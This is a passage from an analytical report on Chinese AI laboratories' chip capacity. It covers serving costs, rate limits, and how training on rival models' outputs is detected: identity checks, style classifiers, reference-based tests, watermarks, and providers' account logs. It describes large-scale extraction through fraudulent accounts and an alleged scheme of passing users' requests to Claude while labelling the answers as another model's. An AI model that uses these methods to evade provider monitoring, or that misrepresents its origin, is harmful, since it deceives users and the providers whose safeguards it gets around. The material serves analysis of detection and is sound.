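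If a company doesn't name its hardware, the parameter count still gives a minimum for the memory it needs to run the model. Even at four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than the memory of eight H200s. Moonshot would need at least 18 H800s to hold a single copy. Serving K3 therefore requires either several well-connected servers or chips with much more memory. GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, would fit in one server of eight H800s at 8 bits.

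Training a model takes more memory than running it, commonly 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also have to store the corrections to each parameter and running averages of those corrections. For K3, that is 34 to 45 terabytes, or roughly 420 to 560 chips with 80 GB each. Moonshot could have used fewer chips if each had more memory, or if it kept some of this data in the servers' ordinary memory. But it probably used far more, since a cluster that small would have taken years to train K3.

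K3's size is consistent with the report that Moonshot trained it partly on Blackwell chips, but also with training on a large cluster of H800s. The model's weights and configuration show how many layers it has and what each one does, but not where Moonshot trained it, so the claims about Blackwell still depend on Kratsios and The Information's sources.

### Which details would be costly to fake?

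The most reliable details are those that the released model needs in order to work. An outsider can calculate the size of V3's cache from its configuration file, and the model would produce nonsense if the published dimensions were wrong. The routing limit is almost as reliable, because outsiders can run V3 with and without it and compare the results. It would also be odd for DeepSeek to restrict a model's choice of experts just to support a story about its chips.

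Published software is good evidence that a laboratory has experience with a particular kind of hardware. DeepSeek released the communication library it built for V3, and Zhao and colleagues report speeds above 40 GB per second per chip, close to the limit of the InfiniBand cards. Anybody with a similar cluster can repeat the measurement. To fake this evidence, DeepSeek would have had to write and tune fast code for chips it did not use. But a company can write code for one cluster and train its model on another, so the library does not establish where V3's final training run took place.

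Published weights reveal less about the number format used in training. DeepSeek released V3's weights in 8 bits, but a laboratory can train in 16 bits and convert the weights afterwards.

A laboratory could easily fake the number of chips it reports. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a batch size of 15,360 sequences of about 4,096 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues report 19.926 seconds for each training step. Together these imply 272.8 billion tokens a day, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues give. The agreement between two documents published five months apart is reassuring, but it could have been arranged with simple arithmetic.

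Some genuine details in a technical report have little to do with hardware limits. DualPipe sends batches through the model from both ends and therefore keeps two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites a later finding that this two-way arrangement was unnecessary. It was an accident of development, and an outsider would have been wrong to attribute it to a feature of the H800.

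DeepSeek could provide much stronger evidence of which chips it used to train V4. It designed V4's training software to be deterministic, so that repeating a calculation gives a bit-for-bit identical result. If it published two consecutive saved states of the model and the data it used between them, outsiders could repeat that training step on Nvidia chips with the same software and settings. Different chips usually add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so an exact match would be very hard to explain if DeepSeek had trained the model on Ascend chips.

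## Prices, rate limits and outages as evidence of serving capacity

DeepSeek did not name the chips behind V4, but anyone can see what it charges for V4 and when it turns customers away. The price is evidence of how much chip time an answer takes, and turning customers away is evidence of how many chips the company has for serving. Both are easy to misread because companies also set prices and limits for commercial reasons.

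### From chip time to a price

The chip cost of an answer is a simple division:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ millions of tokens they process per hour

The price is the cost of serving the model plus a margin or minus a subsidy. The number of tokens served per hour is the hard part of that cost to estimate, because it depends on much more than the model and the chip.

A server processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps its chips busy calculating. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding), fetching the model's weights from memory for each token. Fetching takes longer than calculating, so companies generate answers for many users in a batch and use each fetch for all of them.

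Using only a few of a model's parameters for each token reduces the arithmetic but makes large batches more important. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out, different users' tokens need different experts, so a large batch may require nearly all of V3's parameters. Each expert also handles only about one token in 32. DeepSeek therefore needs far more simultaneous users than the operator of a dense model to get the same saving from batching.

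Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate how the cost of serving R1 falls with scale. If eight H100s serve 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, a million output tokens cost about $21. With 100 users the cost falls to $9.41, but each user gets only 6 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. On 96 H100s with thousands of users, the cost is $0.26. Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival kind of chip, so they have a reason to stress how badly GPUs do at small scale. But the difference is about eightyfold, so even if they exaggerate considerably, a low price is clearly evidence of many customers as well as of good engineering.

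The cost of serving a model also depends on how fast each user receives tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GPU 对比*, a set of measurements on different chips, puts the cost of R1 on H200s at $0.93 per million tokens when each user gets 59 tokens per second, and at $9.94 when each gets 136. On B200s, which belong to the Blackwell generation, the costs at those speeds are $0.20 and $2.13. An estimate made without knowing the chip or the speed could therefore be wrong by a factor of about fifty, even if the model is known.

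Much of a typical prompt, such as the earlier part of a conversation, is text the server has already processed and can take from its key-value cache. When SemiAnalysis replayed real coding sessions for *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, most of each request came from this cache. Two companies with identical price lists can therefore have quite different costs. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task, so the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looks at the cost of results as well as prices per token.

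### DeepSeek's figures for one day

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published most of these quantities for its own service. It was the first time the company had revealed anything about its profits, according to ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures, which cover the 24 hours to noon on 28 February and include everybody who used V3 or R1 through the website, the app or the API. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s:

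226.75 × 8 = 1,814 GPUs

1,814 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

At the busiest time it used 278 servers, or 2,224 GPUs. DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned if every user had paid R1's prices:

| Tokens | Number | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
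| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. The famous margin follows:

(562,027 − 87,072) ÷ 87,072 ≈ 545%

This is profit as a percentage of cost. As a percentage of revenue, the more usual measure, it is 85%.

DeepSeek called the revenue theoretical and said that the real amount was "substantially lower" because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and the app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. It did not publish the real figure. At R1's prices, paid use equal to 15% of the traffic would have covered the rent on the chips. At V3's prices at the time, $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, about a third of the traffic would have had to be paid, even if cached input earned nothing. Neither estimate includes research, training or staff, so DeepSeek could have made a large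 profit on the service and still lost money as a company.

The traffic figures fit the number of servers. DeepSeek reports that a server reads about 73,700 tokens per second, including cached ones, or writes about 14,800. At those rates, the day's traffic required:

608 billion ÷ (73,700 × 86,400) ≈ 95 servers for reading

168 billion ÷ (14,800 × 86,400) ≈ 131 servers for writing

The total is 227, almost exactly the reported average. DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the totals, in which case the match confirms only its arithmetic.

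The disclosure also shows that DeepSeek kept R1's serving costs and price low partly by serving many users at once, each at a low speed. Each user got 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a server producing 14,800 tokens per second was working on about 700 answers at once. Epoch AI had earlier put R1's speed at about 50 tokens per second, so DeepSeek may have served more users per chip as demand grew.

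### How independent hosts provide a check

Because V3's weights are public, outsiders could test DeepSeek's claim on hardware they knew. In May 2025, engineers from SGLang, a program for serving models, ran DeepSeek's model on 96 rented H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each server generated 22,300 tokens per second at a cost of $0.20 per million, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price for V3.

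Dividing the hourly rent of eight chips, at $2 each, by the tokens they write in an hour gives the $0.20, so that figure leaves out the servers that read the prompts. The same calculation for DeepSeek's reported speed gives $0.30. The engineers probably did better because their prompts were all 2,000 tokens long, whereas DeepSeek was handling real traffic, in which each new token followed about 5,000 tokens of earlier text. Their test is much stronger evidence than the consistency of DeepSeek's own figures, because it shows that someone without secret chips could serve V3 for well below DeepSeek's price. The price therefore did not require a subsidy.

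Commercial hosts' prices provide a similar check. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, and competition keeps margins down because the hosts sell nearly the same product. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared hosts' prices for Meta's Llama 3 models with the calculated cost of renting the chips and found that the prices appeared to be less than twice that cost. If that holds for other models, serving one probably costs between half and all of what efficient hosts charge.

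Hosts' prices are a somewhat loose check on cost. A host may sell at a loss to attract customers, or save money by storing the weights less precisely. It may also own Blackwell chips that a Chinese laboratory cannot legally buy, in which case its price is a poor guide to the laboratory's costs. However many hosts offer a model, their prices don't show how many chips its developer has.

For V4-Pro the comparison is rougher still. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) records DeepSeek's peak-hour prices on 23 September 2026 as $1.32 per million tokens for new input and $3.96 for output. If the cost of generating output had risen only in proportion to active parameters since V3, from 37 billion to 49 billion, it would be about $0.40 per million tokens. The real cost is surely higher, because V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters to hold in memory and its users send longer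 texts. But the output price is about ten times this estimate, so it gives no sign of a subsidy.

Serving costs can also fall quickly without any new chips. SemiAnalysis engineers tracked DeepSeek V4 after its release, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days. The early software must have been very poor to allow a gain that large, but a price cut a month after a release is still weak evidence that new chips were delivered.

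### When Chinese laboratories ran short

DeepSeek restricted access twice in early 2025, for different reasons. *Chinese state media blames US for cyberattack that disrupted DeepSeek* (Sankaran, 2025) reported that a cyberattack had forced the company to stop accepting new registrations on 28 January. Registrations seemed to resume about a week later. A security expert quoted in *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* (Landi, 2025) thought the company might have been limiting them "strategically" because of security worries abroad. An outsider who took those days as evidence of a chip shortage could well have been wrong.

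The second restriction is much better evidence. On 6 February, Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reported that developers could no longer add money to their accounts. DeepSeek blamed "current server resource constraints" in a notice quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that even afterwards a DeepSeek representative expected servers to remain constrained during the day. V3's price also rose on 8 February, roughly doubling for input and quadrupling for output, but Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* explains that a promotion had ended.

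DeepSeek's one-day figures come from the same week as the reopening, so they show how many chips it was using when it was short of them. It said it served V3 and R1 "across all nodes" by day and moved some servers to research and training at night. If "all nodes" means every H800 it had, the total was about 2,200, close to the size of V3's training cluster and far below SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000. The phrase could also mean only the servers in a shared pool.

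SemiAnalysis' estimate of 30,000 H20s is harder to reconcile with the shortage. The H20 is well suited to serving, yet DeepSeek says it served both models entirely on H800s. At R1's prices, each H800 would have brought in about $310 a day from paying customers and cost $48 a day to rent, so a company with thousands of working H20s had a strong reason to use them before turning away paying developers. Perhaps the H20s had not arrived, or High-Flyer had them, or there were far fewer than SemiAnalysis believed. The evidence about H100s is weaker because DeepSeek was unlikely to announce that it was serving the public on banned chips.

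The shortage returned with V4. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek said in April 2026 that the model's throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, when large systems of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips would "ship at scale". Gizchina gives V4-Pro's launch price as $1.74 per million input tokens, and the research firm TrendForce expected prices to fall once the Huawei systems arrived. In September the peak price was lower, at $1.32. The arrival of the chips would explain the drop, but so would better software or stronger competition.

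Zhipu's capacity problems began with GLM-4.7. From 23 January 2026, it limited new subscriptions to its coding service to 20% of the usual daily number, citing a temporary shortage of computing resources (Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*). Three weeks later, it raised prices for new subscribers by at least 30% (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). Google Cloud's *GLM 4.7* shows that Google had offered the same model since 6 January. So the chip shortage was Zhipu's, and customers could still get GLM-4.7 elsewhere.

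Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, within days of launching K3. According to TechNode (2026), it had received far more requests in 48 hours than it had projected and was close to its cluster's maximum capacity. *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* (PYMNTS) quotes a company post saying, "Our GPUs are feeling it." K3 also has more than three times the active parameters of K2, the model it replaced, so the same chips would serve perhaps a third as many tokens. Moonshot could therefore have run short of capacity even if it had gained no users.

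Only Moonshot could serve K3 until it released the weights. Releasing weights lets a laboratory draw on other companies' computing power, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* presents as a competitive advantage. It also makes later evidence of the laboratory's own capacity harder to interpret. If Moonshot's queues disappear, that may be because customers moved to another host rather than because Moonshot added capacity.

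These shortages complicate a popular explanation, given in Fortune (2026), that prices are low because companies learned efficiency under the export controls. The efficiency is real, but scarcity by itself pushes prices up. A company that has run out of chips can raise its price until enough customers leave, as Zhipu began to do. Moonshot instead kept what Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) calls "aggressive pricing" and refused new customers, presumably because it wanted to win users while K3 was in the news. So outsiders cannot infer from a low price whether a company has chips to spare.

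### OpenAI rations too

Even the companies with the most chips sometimes close sign-ups, so a closure does not show that a laboratory has few. OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month Pro plan on 10 September 2026, a week after it launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, calling demand "unprecedented" and describing the pause as "the smallest step" that would preserve the broadest access. The plan allows 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan, so a few subscribers can occupy many chips.

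OpenAI had also paused sign-ups for Plus in November 2023. Its available compute was 0.2 gigawatts that year and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to company figures in Osmonbekov's article. It therefore showed the same sign of a shortage before and after a ninefold increase in compute. OpenAI still ran short even though, by the end of 2025, it had several hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek had used at its busiest hour in February of that year.

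A pause in sign-ups shows that demand has approached the capacity a company set aside for it. To estimate the number of chips from that, an outsider needs to know the demand, which is why DeepSeek's count of 776 billion tokens was so useful. Neither Zhipu nor Moonshot published a comparable figure with its announcement. The severity of the restriction helps somewhat, since OpenAI closed one expensive plan while Moonshot closed all new consumer subscriptions. But a company that had badly underestimated demand for a launch would look the same as one with very few chips.

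Other limits have less to do with the number of chips. When OpenAI brought back five-hour usage windows for Plus, Sottiaux said that casual users had been accidentally exceeding their weekly allowance, according to Android Authority. European businesses faced an extra restriction on Astra because OpenAI had no EU data zone for it, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*. A company's own explanation may be self-serving, because customers forgive an outage blamed on high demand more readily than one blamed on most other causes.

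Outages are even less reliable evidence of serving capacity. In spring 2025 a surge of new users stopped many people from signing up or logging in to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* traces the problem to the systems that manage accounts, which do not need AI chips. On 30 July 2026 ChatGPT did run out of processing capacity, but OpenAI (2026) reports that engineers fixed the problem in under an hour and a half by adding and reallocating capacity, so the company had the chips but not where they were needed. A service can also stay up because it passes some requests to another company's model, so uninterrupted service is imperfect evidence of capacity too.

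### Chips for serving and chips for training

Serving and training compete for the same chips when a laboratory can move them between the two, as DeepSeek did every night. On the day it described, it used an average of 51 fewer servers than at the peak, which left about 9,800 GPU-hours for other work:

(278 − 226.75) × 8 × 24 ≈ 9,800 GPU-hours

At that rate, another V3 would take more than nine months. So if DeepSeek had only 2,200 H800s, R1's popularity seriously slowed its research. But customers would have faced the same queues if it had thousands more in a separate training cluster. A lab in the middle of its largest training run may even ration access more strictly than a weaker lab with nothing to train.

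Serving and training also need different hardware. DeepSeek's units for reading prompts had 4 servers each, and its units for writing answers had 18, so a company could spread a large service over many modest sites, which would be very difficult with a pre-training run. A Chinese laboratory could therefore gain a lot of serving capacity from H20s or Ascend 950s without being able to train a larger model on them, although any Nvidia chips this freed could go back to training. Moonshot needs both kinds of capacity. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot wanted the additional Blackwells to train K4, and it would still need them for that even if every K3 customer moved to another host.

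## How training on another model's outputs is detected

A laboratory that is short of chips can reduce its own computing needs by training on the outputs of another company's model, known as the teacher. Outsiders look for traces of this training in the finished model. Such traces can show that the model learned from the teacher's text, but not whether its developer collected that text on purpose. The company that sells the teacher also has records of who sent which requests, so it may be able to identify who collected the text, but it can't tell from those records how the text was used afterwards.

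### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

The easiest check is to ask a model who made it. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer when tested through their APIs. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some gave more than one false answer. The 11 included models from the Allen Institute for AI and the French company Mistral, so the error also occurs outside China. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified their developer also mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

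One would expect these names from a model that was guessing. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that give out another company's links or documentation, typically because their general training data mention popular services. Some models also make things up. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Llama, Gemini and GPT all invented an answer when asked "Who developed PersonGPT?"

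The check also misses real cases. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT's outputs, but it did not get the highest score in the same paper's test for identity errors. A model that calls itself Claude is worth investigating, but the name alone is weak evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs.

### Classifiers of writing style

Language models' outputs have recognisable patterns of layout, vocabulary and grammar. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After the researchers had another model paraphrase every answer and stripped out the formatting, capitals and punctuation, the classifier was still right 56% of the time.

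*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that student models favoured the same grammatical patterns as their teachers, but that shared words and phrases were unreliable for identifying the teacher. A student can also learn a great deal from its teacher and still write differently. Modarres and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell three students from their known teachers, and these were right 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

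*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests the style of the Chinese releases. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 could recognise texts by several Chinese laboratories' earlier models, but it mistook texts by their newest models for Claude's or GPT's. This change is more informative than resemblance alone. Fable 5.2 recognised few texts from any GLM or MiniMax model, so the earlier and newest models in those two families could not be compared this way. However, detectors attributed texts by MiniMax's M2.5 mostly to Claude. That model was released in February 2026, the same month Anthropic accused MiniMax of distillation.

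The main weakness is that a detector can only identify models whose writing it has learned to recognize. If a new Kimi model no longer writes like the old one, for whatever reason, Fable 5.2 has to give some other answer, and Claude and GPT are obvious candidates.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The most developed statistical test comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. One of them works at OpenAI, which is among the accusers. They take text written by a possible teacher and calculate how probable it is according to the suspect model and according to an earlier version of that model:

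score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

The loss is high when a model gives the text a low probability, so a high score means the teacher's text became more probable between the two versions. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. The subtraction corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict. Without it, the measure never identified the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers in the experiment.

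The researchers trained small models on the outputs of known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The test identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. In one experiment, it worked on a student trained on only 32 examples. It also identified R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all seven real models known to have been trained on R1's outputs, six of which were DeepSeek's own.

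In those trials the true teacher was always among the candidates. An investigator doesn't usually know that, so Rawat and colleagues added a rule that reports distillation only if the best candidate leads the second-best by more than a threshold. They tested the rule with the true teacher removed from half of the cases, so always answering "no" would score 50%.

| Models tested | How the threshold was set | Correct | Wrong teacher named after removal of the true one |
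|---|---|---|---|
| Seven real students of R1 | On other students of R1 | 26 of 28 | 0 of 7 |
| 19 experimental students | On other students, with the same teachers | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
| 19 experimental students | Only on students of other teachers | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |

The last row is the worrying one because it applies when an investigator suspects a teacher with no confirmed students. There the test was right only 61% of the time, and it wrongly flagged a model in about a quarter of the cases where that error was possible.

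The test also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the share of teachers identified correctly fell from 100% to zero. American companies commonly hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the test is weakest for the teachers that matter most in this dispute. The researchers could partly make up for this with OpenAI's o1, which uses unusually many characters outside the basic English set. Students trained on its text inherit a preference for those characters. The measured effect was 0.057 to 0.073 in four such students, but one Gemma control reached 0.037, and the researchers treat the preference as a cue rather than proof.

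In the main test, the best match for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was DeepSeek's R1. This complicates any search for an American teacher. If Alibaba trained its model on DeepSeek's outputs, and DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's, Alibaba's model could carry traces of GPT even if Alibaba never sent OpenAI a request. Rawat and colleagues warn that the candidate teachers have probably been trained on one another's outputs.

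Other methods need even more preparation. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, found that tests on single texts barely separated distilled models from independent ones, while pooling evidence from many texts separated them perfectly. Suspect models that had learned from paraphrased text fell between the two groups. The investigators first had to train comparison models of both kinds. With *M* comparison models, the lowest possible p-value (the chance of so strong a result from an independent model) is 1 ÷ (*M* + 1). Reaching the customary 5% therefore takes 19 comparison models, which is easy with small models but infeasible with models the size of Kimi K3.

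A company can also put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into its model's text and then test a suspected student for its effects. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to do this through an API. Further training of the student weakened the evidence, and the method doesn't work for text that the company sold before it introduced the watermark.

### Model output on the open web

All of these tests share the problem that a large model picks up other models' answers from ordinary web pages even if its developer doesn't intend it, as DeepSeek acknowledged for V3's base model.

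DeepSeek gave the same explanation during R1's peer review at *Nature*, and told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The reviewers could not check this against the training data.

Comparing a model with an earlier version can partly solve this problem. Comparing R1 with V3's base model largely cancels out what the base model absorbed from the web, leaving the effect of R1's own training. The method is much less useful for V3's base model itself. Its predecessor learned from an older web that contained less model output, so a higher score could come from the web as easily as from deliberate collection of another model's outputs.

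### What the American companies report from their records

Companies that sell teacher models can see their customers' accounts, payments, network addresses and requests. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times, and put them in writing in its February 2026 memo to the House committee. These descriptions of its evidence don't include the number of requests.

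Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February, with numbers. It attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, to MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. In June the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting more than 28 million responses, as reported by Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. On 10 September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), whose counts add up to about 190 million:

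| Laboratory | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
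| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused, no count | | |

The totals are a poor basis for ranking the laboratories because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's daily rate was well above Moonshot's, although its total was about half as large. Alibaba's June and September counts may also overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

Not every exchange is a training example, either. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. In September it reported that most of Zhipu's exchanges over ten days in June were for cleaning up material Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. But the counts also miss some distillation. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which would appear in Anthropic's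 logs under the original users.

Anthropic has described in general terms how it attributed the traffic. It matched IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and other companies had sometimes seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The accounts attributed to Alibaba shared a single fixed prompt (Exame, 2026).

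A shared prompt links thousands of accounts to one another, but linking them to Alibaba requires other evidence. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The links to named employees would be much stronger evidence if outsiders could see them. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, which contain customers' data and details that would help the people it is trying to catch, but it could let an independent auditor examine a sample.

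### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development. Kratsios of the White House had made a similar general accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

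The advisory lists twelve teacher models from which it says DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But at most four of them, all versions of GPT-4, existed when DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. The list also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1. But in the same passage they call the $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, and that figure is for the original V3.

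The agencies' list for Moonshot includes data from Claude Fable 5, which they say went into Kimi K3. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so the list evidently covers more than the models Moonshot could reach only by misusing an account.

According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory's signs of a campaign include use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. A company that resells access to many ordinary customers could produce the same patterns, so these signs can flag suspicious traffic but can't identify who is behind it.

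### Who accuses, who answers and who else has looked

Anthropic is a commercial rival of the laboratories it accuses, and it also uses the accusation to defend export controls. Its February post says that observers mistake the Chinese laboratories' progress for proof that the controls have failed, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. The agencies work for a government that wants to preserve the American lead. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many readers of the February claims were unsympathetic because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement has little bearing on whether Anthropic's logs are accurate.

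The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not comment on the September report, according to Exame. Beijing rejected the agencies' claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). DeepSeek's statement to the *Nature* reviewers was a denial, but it predates all of these claims by Anthropic. The companies' silence proves little either way, since few companies discuss their training data when they can avoid it.

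Five companies appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's September report. The agencies may well have relied on what the American companies told them, in which case the overlap is weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

In a November 2026 report carried by NDTV, Reuters used different evidence: more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

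Developers in China, including Alibaba, have confirmed in their own publications that they train models on the outputs of American ones. But these are modest, openly described projects, and they don't confirm 151 million exchanges or fraudulent accounts. Reuters reported that Chinese officials, meeting American ones in Chengdu in July, defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

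Stylistic evidence is the closest thing to an outside check on the covert campaigns. It matches the accusations about where the newest models' habits come from, but it doesn't show who collected the text.

### When a rival's API returns Claude's answers

In its September report, Anthropic also claims that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Anthropic says both companies kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude's replies to answer them.

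No outside party has confirmed this. If it is true, an answer from a rival's API may not come from the rival's own model, which makes several kinds of evidence less reliable. A "Kimi" that calls itself Claude might actually be Claude. A classifier that finds Claude's style in text from the API might have been given Claude's own output. A high score for the rival might be partly due to the model the tester meant to compare it with.

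Coding tests are the most exposed, because DeepSeek allegedly chose whose requests to pass on by the kind of tool they used, and testers often run coding tests through such tools. The blind comparisons of Kimi K3 in July 2026 could also have been affected, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights and testers had to use its service. Anthropic does not claim that any benchmark was affected, and 30,000 requests a day may have been a small part of Moonshot's traffic. Testers can rule the problem out by running the published weights on their own servers.

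## How much of the capability distillation explains

Even if a laboratory trained its model on a rival's answers, an outsider judging the laboratory's position at the frontier still needs to know how much those answers contributed and what the laboratory could have done without them.

### What a student learns by imitation

Supervised training on a teacher's outputs gives the student model questions followed by the teacher's reasoning and answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make each token of that text more probable. The many examples show how a good solver works, including when to check a step or abandon an approach.

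A student model can learn from the probabilities a teacher model gives to different possible outputs as well as from its answers, but a closed model usually supplies only the answers (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

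DeepSeek ran a useful comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, one of Alibaba's base models. It fine-tuned one copy on the 800,000 examples it had made with its own models. It trained another by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the results, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
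| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test than the copy trained without a teacher, which did much worse despite generating more than five million answers of its own. The distilled copy also came fairly close to its teacher, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

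The smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but scored far below it on graduate-level science, where guessing among the four choices would give 25%. The student had learned a way of working through problems, but the knowledge that the science questions require didn't transfer as easily, probably because the model was too small to hold it.

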